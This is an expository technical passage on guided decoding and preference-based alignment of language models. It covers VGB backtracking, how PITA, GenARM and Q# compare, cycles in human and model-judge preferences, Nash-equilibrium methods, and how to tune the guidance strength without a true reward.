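Backtracking lets the guided model undo mistakes. In VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, each move either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its reference probability times the estimated value of the new prefix, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current prefix. Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.2. If the average estimated value after one more token is 0.6, VGB adds a token 75% of the time. If that average is only 0.05, the current estimate was probably too high, and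 VGB deletes the last token 80% of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB approaches the ideal distribution even if the values of unfinished text stay wrong by a constant factor, provided the reward of the finished text is exact. The only move from a finished response is back to the prefix before its last token. How often VGB visits that response in the long run therefore depends only on its reference probability and its final reward, and the errors in the values of its prefixes cancel.

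When VGB wrote test cases for Python functions, the distribution of their lengths was about a quarter closer to the ideal than with ordinary token-by-token guidance. In another experiment, on completing sequences of brackets, ordinary guidance often made its first mistake within the first 8 of 17 tokens. The estimated values dropped soon afterwards on average, so there was usually a signal to go back before the end. But the benefit depends on the value model. In the Python task, it disappeared when the value model used only the latest token's features instead of averaging features over all the tokens so far.

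VGB is also slow. Even in a faster version, the upper bound on the number of moves grows with the square of the response's length, so a response ten times as long can take a hundred times as many moves. With a learned reward, VGB approaches the ideal distribution for that reward, which still favors responses the reward overestimates. A direct guide has no separate final reward to correct its values, so the guarantee of reaching the ideal distribution doesn't apply to it.

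## Does the direct route still depend on a true reward?

GenARM and PITA train without computing a reward, but a reward can enter a preference-trained guide in other ways. It can decide which response each label favours. The method may assume that some reward explains people's choices. Researchers may also use a reward to choose settings such as η and to test the finished guide. This is how the methods compare in their main experiments, which were on mathematics for Q# and PITA and on chatbot replies for GenARM:

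| Method | Reward computed in training | Source of the labels | Assumption about preferences | Test of the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q#, true reward | Answer check | No preference labels | None | Answer check |
| Q#, learned reward | Reward model's score | Answer check, then a model judge | Bradley–Terry | Answer check |
| PITA | None | Answer check, then a model judge | Bradley–Terry | Answer check |
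| GenARM | None | People | Bradley–Terry | GPT-4's comparisons |

### Where PITA's labels came from

On GSM8K, Bobbili and colleagues used the mathematics model to label a pair only when the answer check found both completions right or both wrong. The reference model solves 69% of the test problems, so if two completions were independent, exactly one would be right in about 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 = 43% of pairs. Two completions of the same unfinished solution are both right or both wrong more often than independent ones would be, so the mathematics model probably supplied most of the labels. But the answer check supplied every label that separated a right answer from a wrong one, and the accuracy test measures that difference.

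The other two experiments didn't use human labels either. The sentiment classifier that scored the final reviews had also labeled the training preference pairs, and on the star graphs the correct path was always the preferred one.

The classifier's noise-free labels don't record how much better one text is than another. Suppose the greedy continuation of a review scores 0. After token A, every continuation scores 0.1. After token B, half score 3 and half score −0.1. A's continuations always beat the greedy one and B's beat it half the time, so PITA favours A. With η = 1, the exact guide favours B by 9.5 to 1. If human annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model, A's continuations would win 52% of their comparisons and B's would win 71%, so PITA would favour B too. This loss of information may partly explain why PITA did worse on the reviews than Q# with the true reward.

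The experiments therefore show that a guide can learn from labels without access to reward values, but they don't show how well PITA would learn from human labels, which contain mistakes as well as useful disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 81% agreement for human annotation on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. GenARM provides better evidence about learning from human labels, because Xu and colleagues trained it on crowd workers' choices between chatbot replies.

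### When no reward fits the preferences

Bobbili and colleagues derive PITA's formula for the soft value from the Bradley–Terry model, and Xu and colleagues use the same model to prove that GenARM's rewards are general enough. Suppose people prefer response A to response C 60% of the time, and B to C 55% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 and 0.20, so under this model A's reward should be about 0.20 higher than B's, and people should prefer A to B 55% of the time. But 70% of them might choose B when they compare the two directly, perhaps because B contradicts an error in A that nobody notices when A appears next to C.

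No three rewards can produce all these percentages. If C is the greedy completion, PITA never compares A with B, so it favours A. With η = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.8.

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three pairs ranks B first, but every prediction is wrong by about 8 percentage points. It predicts that A beats C 52% of the time, B beats C 63% and B beats A 62%. The ranking also depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If comparisons of A with C and of B with C are each more than eight times as common as those of A with B, the reward model ranks A first.

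*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point more generally. A fitted reward measures a response against the other responses in the dataset, so it can change when a different model writes those responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on how researchers sampled the pairs and which loss they used.

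In the example, the majority's choices still have a consistent order, with B first, A second and C last. A cycle is more serious because no reward can even rank the responses in a way that agrees with every majority choice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward can match the majority's choice in every pair if and only if there is no cycle.

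Cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators rank them partly at random. We can't infer from this how often cycles occur among the few plausible replies to a real prompt.

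Automatic judges, which could supply PITA's labels, also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these violations are probably noise, since a judge that finds three answers about equally good will sometimes contradict itself. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as a sign of unreliable judgements and filters them out. It acknowledges that filtering can discard real preferences, for instance when one response is more accurate and another more creative.

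*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise alone could explain language models' inconsistent choices. Under Bradley–Terry and similar models, if B usually beats A and A usually beats C, then B's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. The earlier example breaks this rule, because B beats A 70% of the time but beats C only 55%. The language models' preferences remained significantly intransitive for every combination of model and dataset. One dataset was about moral dilemmas, so the problem may be smaller when models judge the quality of replies.

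### Methods for general preferences

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO, the fine-tuning method that scores a response by its win rate against a fixed set of opponents. In the example, if each response faces A, B and C equally often and wins half its comparisons with itself, the win rates are 47% for A, 58% for B and 45% for C, so B correctly ranks first. The win rate is still a kind of reward, and changing the opponents can change the ranking.

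Munos and colleagues let the opponent change too. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people will prefer, then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a language model that no other model beats more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium model always writes B, which beats both alternatives. In the cycle with three equal groups of annotators, it writes each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues show that maximizing a fitted reward instead selects a single response when the cycle is nearly balanced, and that a tiny change in the mix of annotators can change which one.

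Both of these methods fine-tune the language model. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, present what they believe is the first method for general preferences that leaves the weights unchanged:

1. The reference model writes N complete responses.
2. A preference model compares every pair.
3. An algorithm finds the mixture of these responses that is hardest to beat.
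4. The method draws the final response from that mixture.

They tested it with 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the results with reference answers, and draws counted as half a win. The win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on general helpfulness and from 23.9% to 48.8% on instruction following. Each test had only 100 prompts, but the last two gains are too large to be due to chance. On summaries, the method roughly matched a model fine-tuned with DPO. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from allowing for cycles, since choosing the best of 64 responses would help even without that.

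This method is not yet a decoding guide, because it only chooses among finished responses. With 64 responses, it needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt. It removes the single reward score but still requires a separate preference model trained in advance.

Allowing any pattern of preferences also makes errors more damaging. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the preference model's error times a factor that measures how rarely the reference model writes the responses that matter. If it writes such a response 1% of the time, the factor is 100. With a reward model, the factor is the square root of that, or 10.

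A token-by-token version seems possible. The exact formula for the soft value works for any fixed score of a finished response, so a method like Q# could use the win rate against a fixed set of opponents as its reward. It would need to estimate each completion's win rate from several comparisons, because using single wins and losses leads to over-optimism. A Nash version would be harder because the opponents improve along with the guide, so every round would require new scores and a new guide. Nobody seems to have published either version.

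### When an automatic checker is available

If a program can check the answers, converting its results into preference pairs makes little sense. On GSM8K, Q# with the true reward did at least as well as PITA and needed no labels from a model judge. Pairs also discard information, because a preference label can't show whether the checker marked both completions right or both wrong.

A checker also makes tuning easier. With the guide trained by Zhou and colleagues, a developer can try many values of η on held-out problems and keep the one that best balances accuracy and KL divergence. Hanneke and colleagues note that their setting, which uses good-or-bad labels, matches tasks with an automatic checker.

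Preferences are more useful when no such program exists, as with advice or summaries, but the developer then has no reward to use in choosing η or deciding when to stop training. Bobbili and colleagues did have a checker in PITA's experiments. They held back 10% of the GSM8K training problems for validation and stopped after two rounds because performance was converging. Without the checker, they would have needed another way to measure performance.

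### Choosing η without a true reward

When one response always wins, longer training keeps widening the fitted reward gap, so the stopping point can matter as much as η. Suppose a classifier like PITA's predicts a 95% chance of winning after short training and 99% after longer training. The odds rise from 19 to 99, a factor of 5.2. With η = 0.1, the token's weight rises by a factor of about 15 million.

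Labels can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response, it still has a 51% chance of winning all three comparisons out of three. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models usually handle this better than DPO because regularization keeps their scores finite. A direct guide needs a similar safeguard, such as stopping early.

Held-out preference labels can help decide when to stop training, for example when the guide no longer gets better at predicting them. But they only measure how accurate the guide's scores are. They can't show how strongly to apply those scores, because changing the strength η changes the generated text, and the old labels don't cover the new text.

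A developer can measure the KL divergence without labels and rule out settings that move too far from the reference model. People then have to compare the guided responses to choose among the remaining settings. With 400 comparisons per setting, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Testing five values of η at two stopping points would take 4,000 comparisons, half as many as the 8,000 labels in the earlier example of training PITA. An automatic judge could narrow the list with fewer human comparisons, but the final choice would then partly reflect the judge's biases.

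Hosseini and colleagues report that one version of their method does not need such tuning, because its win rate hardly changed with the regularization weight. But that weight limits how far the mixture moves in each step of the calculation, not how far the result moves from the reference model. The number of responses has a greater effect on how strong the selection is, and the win rate on summaries rose as that number grew from 1 to 64.

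Choosing the setting with the highest measured win rate also overstates how good that setting is. If ten settings were equally good, the highest measured win rate would be almost 4 points too high on average, so the chosen setting should be retested on new comparisons. It should also be compared directly with the next-best settings. One value of η could beat the unguided model 60% of the time and another 55%, yet people who saw both guided responses could choose the second 70% of the time.
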